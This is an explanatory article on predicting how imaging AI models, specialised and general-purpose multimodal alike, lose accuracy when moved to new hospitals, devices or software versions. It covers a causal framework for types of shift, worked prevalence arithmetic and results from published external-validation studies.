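# Predicting where multimodal AI models fail at new sites and on new imaging devices

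## What changes when an imaging model moves to a new site or device

An imaging model is a computer program that takes a picture and judges what it shows, for instance whether a tissue slide contains tumour or an X-ray shows a broken bone. Its developers usually measure its accuracy on images from one or a few sites, and it often does worse when other people use it elsewhere, on different machines and patients. For years this was a problem with specialised models, each built for one task. Hospitals can now also use general-purpose multimodal models, which are large models that take both images and text and were not built for a single imaging task. The best-known families are GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the most capable members are called frontier models.

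Suppose a hospital wants such a model to flag two findings on portable chest X-rays, which staff take at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. The findings are pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung, and pleural effusion, fluid in the same space. The model did well at another hospital (the tested site), but nobody has tried it at this one (the new site). The new site should eventually run an external validation, a test on data from a place that contributed nothing to the model's development. Before then, someone has to decide whether the model is worth that effort and which errors the test should look for.

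Acquisition shift is a change in how a hospital captures or processes its images (the device, its settings, the software or the file export) while what the images depict stays the same. Site shift covers every difference between two places of use, including acquisition, the patients, how common the disease is, how people label it and the workflow. A software update on an X-ray unit can cause acquisition shift even without a move.

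### The state, the image and the label

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), which classifies the differences between two datasets by which step in producing the data changed. It uses three variables: z is the true state of the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly; x is the image, an imperfect measurement of z; and y is the label, the answer the model should give. For the chest X-rays, z includes whether there is air or fluid around the lung, x is the film, and y is the reference label, which is used to score the model but may itself be wrong.

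In its simplest form the scheme has three factors:

p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(x|z) · p(y|z)

The first factor, p(z), is how often each state of the chest occurs among the patients. The second, p(x|z), is how likely the equipment is to produce a given image of a chest in that state. The third, p(y|z), is how likely the reference process is to assign a given label to a chest in that state. Each kind of shift changes only one of these factors.

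| Shift | Factor that changes | In Castro and colleagues' notation | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | p(x\|z) | P(X\|Z) | Another make of portable unit, with stronger edge sharpening |
| Population | p(z) | P(Z) | Older patients, more of them with tubes and earlier surgery |
| Prevalence | p(z), in the share of chests that have the finding | P(Y) | Effusion on 2% of films instead of 20% |
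| Manifestation | p(z), among the chests that have the finding | P(Z\|Y) | Mostly small pneumothoraces instead of large ones |
| Labelling ("annotation shift") | p(y\|z) | P(Y\|X) | Labels from radiologists' reports instead of CT scans |

The third column differs from the second because Castro and colleagues first ask which way the causation runs. If the label comes from a separate test, such as a biopsy, the disease causes the appearance of the image. If a person reads the label off the image, the image causes the label, and the last factor in the formula becomes p(y|x). To tell the two cases apart, they ask whether the label would have come out differently if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a chest film would change a radiologist's reading of it but not a label taken from a CT scan of the same chest. Labels drawn from radiology reports fall in between, since the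 radiologist may have relied on blood tests or other results as well as on the film.

Suppose the new hospital's films are a little blurry and its radiologists label those same films. The model and the radiologists will both miss some faint effusions, and the evaluation will count the model's misses as correct negatives. The results can therefore fail to show a real loss of image quality, because the same blur affected the labels.

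A forecaster can also use the scheme to decide what to find out. A change in population alone, with labels read off the image, should do little harm to a model that fits its data well. Castro and colleagues call this case directly transportable, but they don't claim that it covers kinds of patient missing from the training data. Correcting for a change in prevalence alone takes one number, the new site's prevalence, and some arithmetic. The only clean remedy for a change in labelling is to label cases again, and correcting for a change in manifestation requires strong assumptions about how the disease now looks. Many techniques for acquisition shift are designed to make the new images resemble the old ones, but they can fail, or even do harm, when prevalence changes at the same time.

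The factors are harder to separate in practice than in the table. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, treats acquisition shift as a change in the function that turns the hidden state into the picture, x = f(z). *RadEdit* (2023), which tests medical models on artificially edited images, counts patient positioning and image markings among the things that acquisition shift affects. Markings fit the formula well enough, but positioning fits it badly for portable chest films, because lying down changes the chest as well as the view of it. Fluid spreads out behind the lung, and air rises to the front. It is safest to record the patient's position separately rather than assign it to one of the factors.

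Several shifts often occur at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer dataset collected on a high-resolution research scanner from mostly younger patients, and a hospital that wants to use the resulting model on ordinary scanners with older patients. Both image quality and age would differ from the training data. The model may also have learned to use image quality as a sign of cancer risk. A cue that goes with the right answer in the data without causing it is called a shortcut, and shortcuts are among the main reasons why a model's accuracy doesn't carry over to new sites and devices.

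### What a general-purpose model does with an image

A multimodal model usually has a vision encoder that divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, called features. A connecting layer converts these features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the features together with the text of the prompt and writes its answer piece by piece.

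Later reasoning cannot recover detail that the encoder loses. For example, the fine line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung may disappear when the image is shrunk. The model's answer also depends on the text it receives with the image. The formula above leaves out the prompt because Castro and colleagues had in mind models that take only an image. For a general-purpose model, the prompt is another input that can differ between sites. One site might send "Rule out pneumothorax after line placement" with the film, which hints at the answer, while another sends the film alone.

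Frontier models also differ from specialised ones in their training data. Machine-learning researchers usually describe a risky input as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. With a specialised model, an engineer can in principle compare the training images with the new ones. Outsiders cannot do this for frontier models, and "out-of-distribution" is also harder to define for them.

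Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that such a model is trained in stages on different data, first on a huge mixed collection, then on examples of instructions and answers, then with further tuning on people's preferences and the like. They define an input as out-of-distribution relative to a stage, so an input can be familiar from one stage but new relative to another. For example, portable chest films might be plentiful in the first stage, but the second stage might rarely pair them with the instruction "answer yes or no for each of these findings". The model would then fail to follow the instruction despite having the knowledge. Improving the prompt might fix this, while replacing the X-ray machine would not help. Wang and colleagues also note that the first stage of a proprietary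 model is often only partly observable, or not at all.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of the limits of language models, shows how hard it is to obtain inputs that are certainly new to a model. The study trained a model from scratch, letter by letter, on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then gave it misspelled words. This works for a toy model, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the equivalent for GPT-6 Astra.

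Public documentation reveals very little about what a model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. Training data were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl, a vast public copy of the web, as a source of text. It describes the other public sources only as "broad, multi-domain text and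 image datasets", which doesn't show whether they include X-rays.

The same is true of other providers. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. By early December 2026 it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, and 46 models still lacked one that the lab thinks the law requires. For usefulness, it gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ and Gemini 3 Pro a C. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers that name Common Crawl do not state which version they used, and none had listed the websites it crawled itself. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* page notes that Anthropic's summary also describes no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl.

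So the hospital cannot tell how many portable chest films the model has seen, or whose machines they came from. It also cannot rule out that the model saw the tested site's images during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. If the tested hospital once released its films as a public dataset, the model may have done well there partly because it had trained on them, and some of the apparent loss at the new hospital would only reflect the absence of that advantage.

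Because nobody can compare the new site with the training data, the practical alternative is for someone with access to both hospitals to compare it with the tested site, where the model's accuracy is known. Castro and colleagues' scheme allows for this, since it applies equally to differences between the data that developers worked with and the patients the model will be used on. However, a difference between the two hospitals no longer proves that the model will perform poorly, because the new hospital's machine may be the most common in the world, and the training data may include thousands of its images.

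### Three different predictions

A forecast that a model will do worse at a new site or on a new device is often right but rarely useful. It combines three separate predictions: whether accuracy will fall, by how much, and on which findings and in which direction. Separating them takes a few measures.

Sensitivity is the share of films with the finding that the model flags, and specificity is the share of films without it that the model doesn't flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a film. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random film with the finding above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Machine Learning and Deep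 Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) adds two criteria that none of these metrics captures, whether the benefits of acting on the model's output outweigh the drawbacks and whether patients end up better off.

With a general-purpose model, the measures also depend on the elicitation format, meaning how the user asks for an answer. A model that answers only yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, with no threshold to adjust. To calculate a meaningful AUROC, the hospital has to ask the model for a graded score on each finding.

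A mammography study shows how far the three predictions can come apart. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took several models trained on images from Duke University and tested them on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells detection software. One of them was VGG16, an older general-purpose image network adapted to the task. Its AUROC for malignancy went from 0.88 at Duke to 0.80 at Emory, with overlapping confidence intervals, so even the first question, whether accuracy fell at all, has no firm answer. But the team had also fixed a threshold on the Duke data and carried it over unchanged:

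| VGG16 at the Duke threshold | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 29 of 36 (81%) | 26 of 27 (96%) | 312 of 447 (70%) |
| Benign masses left alone | 35 of 42 (83%) | 33 of 76 (43%) | 0 of 2 |

At Emory, the model's specificity fell from 83% to 43%, so it wrongly flagged more than half of the benign masses. At iCAD, under the same threshold, it missed three cancers in ten. A forecast of a modest loss of AUROC at Emory would have been correct, but it would not have prepared the clinic for so many false alarms. The samples are small, particularly the 27 cancers at Emory, but the fall in specificity there is too large to put down to chance alone. Whether errors shifted towards false alarms or missed cancers depended on the pairing of model and site, so VGG16 can't be described as a model that simply "over-calls".

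A cancer model for tissue slides showed the same pattern as VGG16 at Emory, but more strongly. Paun, Taciuc and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN*, trained a network on tumours of the mouth and throat and tested it on lymph nodes. Sensitivity fell only from 93.0% to 90.7%, but specificity fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Anyone who checked only sensitivity would have thought that the model worked well on the new tissue. This was a bigger change than a new scanner, since the type of tissue changed as well.

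A useful forecast for the chest films is specific about both the finding and the type of error. The same move could lead to more missed pneumothoraces, which endanger patients, and more false alarms for effusion, which waste radiologists' time. One might guess, for example, that heavy shrinking of the image hurts detection of a small pneumothorax, which may show only as a fine line, more than detection of a large effusion, which whitens much of the film. This is only a guess, but it is specific enough to test.

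### When only the prevalence changes

One consequence of a move takes no guessing. Suppose the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 for effusion at both hospitals. The tested hospital took its films mainly from intensive care, where 20% showed an effusion. The new hospital also takes bedside films of patients who are much less ill, and 2% of its films show one. For every 1,000 films:

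| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Films with an effusion | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Effusions missed | 20 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 90% | 90% |

The general formula for the share of flags that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

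Image quality, overall accuracy and AUROC are the same at both hospitals. But radiologists at the tested hospital learn that a flag is usually right, while those at the new one learn that five flags in six are wrong and may begin to ignore them all. For 69% of flags to be right at the new hospital, with sensitivity still at 0.90, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%. Aziz and colleagues point out that an AUROC from a study that selected its cases and controls does not determine how many flags will be right in practice, and that for rare conditions even a small false-positive rate can produce more false referrals than true detections.

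A change in prevalence also makes a model's stated confidence wrong. Suppose the model gives a film a 50% chance of effusion, and such estimates were well calibrated at the tested hospital, where prevalence was 20%. At a new hospital with a prevalence of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 4, or about twelve times lower. Dividing the film's even odds by twelve gives a correct probability of between 7% and 8%. A general-purpose model cannot make this correction unless someone tells it where the film comes from, and even then it may not use the information properly.

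This arithmetic assumes that effusions look the same at both hospitals and differ only in number, which is often not true in real moves. A hospital whose patients are less severely ill will probably also see smaller effusions, which are harder to detect. If so, the change of prevalence comes with a change of manifestation, in the terms of the table above. Sensitivity will then fall below 0.90, and the 16% will be too optimistic.

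### What to write down before a move

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019 preprint) has a short table of attributes to compare between the site where a model was developed and the site where it will be used: the make-up of the patient group, how subjects entered the dataset, the device and protocol, the split between training and test data, and the annotation process. A general-purpose model needs a longer list, because the image goes through more steps before it reaches the model and is accompanied by text. The hospital should fill in each row twice, once for the site where the model was tested and once for its own.

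| What may change | What to record | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Device and settings | Maker and model, portable or fixed, exposure, position of the patient | p(x\|z) |
| Reconstruction software | Version, sharpening, noise reduction | p(x\|z) |
| Export | Windowing, PNG or JPEG and its quality, image size before and after the provider's resizing, text burned into the image, original file or photo of a screen | p(x\|z) |
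| Accompanying text and prompt | Exact wording, clinical details supplied, elicitation format, model version and date | Outside the formula |
| Patients | Age, ward, severity, tubes and implants, which films the test left out | p(z) |
| Prevalence | Share of films with each finding, counted separately | p(z) |
| Labelling | Who labelled, from what evidence, how they treated doubtful cases | p(y\|z) or p(y\|x) |

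Image export deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can differ between two hospitals that own the same X-ray machine and does not appear in the machine's specifications. An X-ray detector commonly records thousands of shades of grey, but an ordinary PNG or JPEG file holds 256. Windowing determines which part of the original range is spread over those 256 shades, and a poor choice can flatten the faint contrast that separates lung from air. JPEG compression then discards fine detail, and the provider may shrink the picture before the encoder receives it. If a doctor photographs the monitor with a phone, the photo also adds glare, tilt and the pattern of the screen's pixels.

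The last item in the row on patients can matter even at the tested hospital, where a study may have dropped films that were crooked, underexposed or hard to label. Castro and colleagues class exclusion by image quality as a source of acquisition shift, because the test set then contains better images than the hospital produces day to day. Bedside films, for example, are often crooked. A model that scores well on the clean films could therefore lose accuracy on the same hospital's unfiltered films, even without moving to a new site.

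Moffett and colleagues went through all five shifts for their mammograms. At Duke, GE machines made 63 of the 78 test images; at Emory, Hologic machines made every one. Emory had also prepared its images with proprietary windowing software, and its patients were younger. Malignant masses made up 36 of 78 images at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 cases at iCAD. One radiologist had labelled the shape of the masses' margins at Duke, while several had done so at the other two sites, and radiologists are known to disagree on this judgement. The team considered the malignancy results more reliable than the margin results because biopsies had settled the malignancy labels at every site. The boxes around the masses also differed, because Emory's radiologists had drawn theirs for clinical use and left more room.

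### One drop, several causes

A completed list usually shows that several rows have changed at once, so a single test result cannot be used to separate their effects. Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) openly acknowledge this problem in *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*. They used labelled images from three public collections to build models that sort small squares of breast tissue into tumour and non-tumour. To test the method at an unfamiliar institution, they removed one collection, BRACS, from every stage of training, trained again, and tested on 271 squares from 22 BRACS patients. The AUROC of their first method was 0.85 in the internal test and 0.74 on BRACS.

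The team names three causes for the drop on BRACS, but its study design cannot separate them. First, the BRACS slides came from a different scanner and staining protocol, which changes p(x|z). Second, the BRACS labels covered a spectrum of lesions, which the team had to reduce to two classes. The other collections draw the line between those classes elsewhere, so part of the drop may be a disagreement about how to label borderline cases. Third, the BRACS test set was small and had a different balance of classes.

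Of the team's three explanations, only scanner and labels are likely to lower AUROC systematically. AUROC does not depend on class balance, which was similar anyway, at 45% tumour on BRACS and 50% in the internal test. The small sample makes the estimate less precise but does not tend to lower it. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.66 to 0.82 on BRACS and from 0.77 to 0.92 internally, and they overlap, so the true loss could be much smaller or much larger than 0.11. Under the scheme, there is another possible cause, which the team did not list. A collection rich in borderline lesions may be harder to classify, which would be a change in p(z) rather than an effect of the scanner or labels.

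The paper is also unclear about whether the team evened out staining colours before the BRACS test. Its methods section describes doing so for all the slides, but its discussion of the BRACS result states that the team applied no such step. If the team did apply it, much of the colour difference was gone before the test, so the scanner and stain are less likely causes of the result. Otherwise, they remain strong candidates.

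The experiment therefore cannot show that the new scanner alone caused the fall from 0.85 to 0.74. Zhaksylyk and colleagues want a follow-up with four or more institutions, each left out in turn, and a run with and without the colour correction. A more direct way to isolate a cause is to hold the others constant. Scanning the same slides on two machines changes only p(x|z), and having pathologists from two institutions label the same slides changes only the labelling. The hospital with the chest X-rays should not expose its patients to a second dose of radiation just for a comparison, but it can export the same films in both hospitals' formats and ask radiologists from both to read the same hundred films.

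## How much accuracy imaging models have lost at new hospitals and on new devices

Few experiments isolate a single cause of lost accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from simpler studies, in which researchers train a model on images from one place, test it on images from another and report its scores on both. The results show how often models lost accuracy after such a move, and how much they lost. A forecaster can use this as a base rate and adjust it for the case at hand. All the models described here are specialised.

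### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

The best-known case is also close to the running example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest films from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They trained a standard image network on films from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on patients it had not seen. The figures are AUROCs for pneumonia:

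| Training films | New patients, same source as training | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | – | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between performance at a model's training hospitals and performance elsewhere, and the model did significantly worse elsewhere in three of them. The exceptions were the two single-hospital models tested in Indiana, where the lack of a significant difference mostly reflects how small the test was. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the AUC of 0.756 runs from 0.674 to 0.838, which is consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of more than 0.12.

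The biggest fall in the table, from 0.931 to 0.815, is misleading in a different way, because most of it comes from an inflated starting score. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the films by hospital alone would score 0.861 on the combined test. The network could probably have done something similar, since another network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films from these two. Within either hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the combined model scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Its 0.815 in Indiana is slightly better than both.

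Inflated home scores don't seem to explain the whole drop. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. With a prevalence of 5% at each, the model scored 0.739 at home and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at home and 0.641 in Indiana. The unbalanced data raised the home score and seem to have lowered the Indiana one, although the second effect is uncertain with only 39 cases.

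The fall in AUROC also understates the change a user would have noticed. The team reset the threshold on each test set so that the model caught about 95% of the pneumonias. The Mount Sinai model's specificity was then 43% at Mount Sinai, 18% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is less reliable than the NIH figure, because with 39 cases the threshold depends on the one or two hardest films. Between Mount Sinai and NIH, AUROC fell by 0.085, while false alarms rose from 57% to 82% of the films without pneumonia.

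These hospitals differed in much more than their X-ray machines. About 80% of the Mount Sinai films with a recorded type were portable, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels counted a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the labels in the other two datasets were stricter. The accuracy losses therefore come from site shift as a whole, and nobody can say how much of them the X-ray machines caused.

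### The same tissue on a second scanner

Scanning the same slides on two devices gives a cleaner test of how the scanner affects accuracy. Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, used a public collection of breast-cancer images in which every piece of tissue was scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner. The task was to grade how abnormal the cell nuclei look. They trained on Aperio images only and tested on 120 images from each scanner.

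F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. For the study's best colour model, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.39 on moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 on severe abnormality, but only from 0.46 to 0.37 on mild abnormality. AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. The patients and tissue were the same, so the losses are due entirely to acquisition shift.

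There are reasons not to expect every scanner change to do this much damage. The model was already weak, and only 22 of the test images showed severe abnormality. The team had also chosen it from three colour models because it scored best on the same Aperio images. The other two had an F1 of only 0.08 on the severe class, so the chosen model's 0.44 may be partly luck, and the scanner change may not explain all of the fall. The team also trained the models without artificial colour variation, a common way to make them more robust, because they wanted to see how sensitive the models were without it.

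Their second experiment changed the hospital too. They trained models to recognise prostate cancer on slides from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and tested them on 534 small images from Radboud University in the Netherlands. Two colour models had the same F1 on Karolinska slides, 0.69, so a buyer could not have used that score to choose between them. On the Radboud images, one had an F1 of 0.50 and the other 0.11. The second model's AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing, and it found only 6% of the cancerous images.

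Accuracy lost on a new device can sometimes be recovered by retraining only part of the system. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system for three-dimensional eye scans. One network turns the scan into a map of tissues, and another uses the map to suggest how urgently the patient needs a specialist. The error rate rose steeply on a second type of scanner, but retraining the first network brought it back down, and the second network still worked without retraining. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model over the internet usually has no separate image-processing network that it can retrain.

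### From dermoscope to smartphone

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change in imaging device in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. They developed a model on 11,259 images from two collections made up largely of dermoscopy (photographs of the skin taken through a lit magnifier), then tested it on 1,376 smartphone photos from Brazil. The model chose among four diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, ordinary mole and benign keratosis.

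Balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the four classes, fell from 76.5% to 61.9%, while average AUROC fell only from 0.926 to 0.880. For melanoma, AUROC stayed at 0.86, but sensitivity fell from 67% to 41%, and the model misclassified 43% of melanomas as moles.

A model can have a high AUROC for melanoma and still misdiagnose melanomas. AUROC for melanoma measures how reliably melanomas get higher melanoma scores than other lesions do, but the model answers "melanoma" only if it also scores that diagnosis above the other three. On the phone photos, melanomas still ranked above other lesions about as reliably as before, but "mole" often got the highest score. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy also grew from 6 to 21 percentage points.

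The mix of diagnoses changed along with the camera. Moles fell from 70% of the development images to 18% of the phone photos, while basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% to 61%. To measure the effect, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers of each diagnosis from both sets. The gap in average F1 shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so the mix of diagnoses explains roughly a quarter of it. The rest could come from the phones, the patients or the way the two groups of doctors chose what to photograph.

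The phone photos included only 52 melanomas, so the 41% has a sampling error of about 13 points either way. The fall is twice that size, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### A software update on the same machine

The most worrying case for a hospital is a model that fails without being moved to a new site or device. Researchers ran a commercial cancer-detection program on 55,916 past examinations from a regional breast-screening service in Scotland, all taken on five machines of the same make and model. The program's AUROC was excellent (0.95), but at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

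The vendor then worked out a stricter threshold from local data, and the researchers plotted the recall rate month by month. On four of the machines the rate suddenly jumped, at a different time for each. The cause, recorded in the image files, was the manufacturer's upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The detection program itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8% and 13% before the upgrade to between 24% and 39% afterwards.

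This is stronger evidence than most in the record, because a change in the women attending or in the season would not have affected each machine just when its software changed. The first human reader, looking at the same images, had a monthly recall rate of 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it. So version 1.8 changed the images in some way that disrupted the program but left the radiologists largely unaffected. Using a separate threshold for each software version lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%, and the program still flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

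Ordinary image acquisition settings also affect accuracy. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) evaluates 11 AI models from a public competition on 28,278 mammograms from one American health system. Depending on the setting, sensitivity varied by up to 10% and specificity by up to 5%, after adjustment for several clinical factors. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with lower specificity for the combined AI models but not for radiologists, while firmer breast compression was associated with lower specificity for radiologists but not for the combined models. A radiologist's impression that the images look fine is therefore weak evidence that a model will interpret them accurately.

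### Moves that cost little

Some models still perform well on new devices. In *Automatic segmentation of liver structures in multi-phase MRI*, Raab, Strotzer and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to outline the liver and its surroundings on scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then tested them on 47 scans from two weaker 1.5-tesla scanner models at the same clinic. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and a radiologist's, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

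| Structure | nnU-Net, 3 T → 1.5 T | Swin UNETR, 3 T → 1.5 T |
|---|---|---|
| Liver tissue | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Portal vein | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.61 |
| Hepatic veins | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.51 |
| Lesions | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.25 |
| Abdominal aorta | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.91 |
| Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.28 → 0.00 |

nnU-Net, a widely used design, kept its accuracy on five of these six structures. Swin UNETR, a newer design, lost accuracy on all six. The two had been almost equally accurate on liver tissue in data from the source they were trained on.

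The networks failed completely on ascites at the lower field strength, even though all the scanners came from Siemens, the clinic was the same, and one radiologist drew all the reference outlines. Raab and colleagues suggest that the fluid looks different at that field strength. The result comes from few patients and a structure that the networks had never outlined well, so it is weak evidence about fluid in general. But nnU-Net's average score over the six structures fell by only 0.06, so the average alone would not reveal the complete failure on one of them.

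For liver tissue, the Dice score stayed at 0.97, but the average error in the liver's volume rose from 3% to 10%. Surgeons use such volumes to decide how much liver they can safely remove. The 10% figure has a wide confidence interval (2% to 19%), so the true rise may be smaller.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system performed about the same on machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE, but it recalled 6.3% of women on an older Hologic model and 10.9% on a newer one. A hospital that recorded only the manufacturer would have missed this difference.

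The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with no effect on patients' care. They had set its thresholds on images from around 2016. In the first period it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team raised the threshold, its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. AUROC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, even though the original threshold would have sent far more women for checks than the services intended.

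### The base rate

The table leaves out Zech and colleagues' combined model because its home score was inflated.

| What changed | Case | New test set | Tested site → new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pneumonia, NIH to Mount Sinai (Zech and colleagues) | 8,388 films | AUROC 0.750 → 0.695 |
| Hospital | Pneumonia, Mount Sinai to NIH | 22,062 films | AUROC 0.802 → 0.717 |
| Hospital | Pneumonia, NIH to Indiana | 3,807 films, 39 positive | AUROC 0.750 → 0.725 |
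| Hospital | Pneumonia, Mount Sinai to Indiana | The same films | AUROC 0.802 → 0.756 |
| Hospital | Prostate cancer, two models (Srisermphoak and colleagues) | 534 images | AUROC 0.77 → 0.61 and 0.78 → 0.38 |
| Scanner only | Breast-cancer nuclei (Srisermphoak and colleagues) | 120 images | AUROC 0.67 → 0.55; F1 0.71 → 0.39 and 0.44 → 0.14 in two classes |
| Camera, patients and prevalence | Skin lesions (Shakir and colleagues) | 1,376 photos | AUROC 0.926 → 0.880; balanced accuracy 76.5% → 61.9% |
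| MRI scanner, same clinic | Liver, nnU-Net (Raab and colleagues) | 47 scans | Dice 0.97 → 0.97 for liver, 0.44 → 0.00 for ascites |
| Machine software only | Scottish breast screening | Four machines | Monthly recall 8–13% → 24–39% |
| Years, with the same threshold | London breast screening (Kelly and colleagues) | 9,266 women | AUROC 0.98 → 0.98; recall two to three times the human rate |

The nine changes in AUROC range from no loss to a loss of 0.40, with a median loss of 0.055. Nine comparisons, several from the same study, would be weak evidence on their own, but they agree fairly well with the largest count of this kind in radiology. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared the internal and external scores of 86 algorithms. Of these, 81% did worse externally, 49% lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and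 24% lost at least 0.10.

A reasonable starting estimate for a specialised model is therefore a four-in-five chance of some loss, an even chance of losing 0.05 or more, and a one-in-four chance of losing 0.10 or more. The loss has no obvious upper limit. In *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, a study from early in the pandemic, one network was trained to separate COVID chest films from healthy ones, then tested with healthy films from a different public collection. Its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity 0.00, which means it classified practically every healthy chest as COVID, probably because it had learned to tell the collections apart.

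These odds concern how well a model ranks cases. They are a much weaker guide to how many cases it will flag, and models have done worse on that measure. The recall rate in Scotland roughly tripled after a software update. False alarms on benign masses also more than tripled when Moffett and colleagues moved VGG16 from Duke to Emory. A forecaster should predict the number of flags separately, with a much wider range.

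Accuracy figures can also leave out images that a model never judged. In an earlier comparison on stored photographs, deep learning missed far fewer cases of diabetic eye disease than human graders. But Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that when nurses in Thai clinics began using a Google system for the same disease, it rejected many of their photos as ungradable, so those patients got no result from it. Retrospective studies routinely exclude images too. In Scotland, the vendor's own rules removed 3.9% of the examinations before anyone calculated an AUROC.

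### How far to trust it

The evidence on accuracy loss is incomplete. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, covers 535 deep-learning studies published from 2015 to 2019, but only 77 provided usable external results. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* excluded 184 of the 211 papers assessed in full, mostly for lack of an external dataset. Papers that do test externally may still not show how much accuracy was lost, because they may not report internal results for comparison. Of the 13 studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, eight reported external results and six reported internal ones, but only one reported both.

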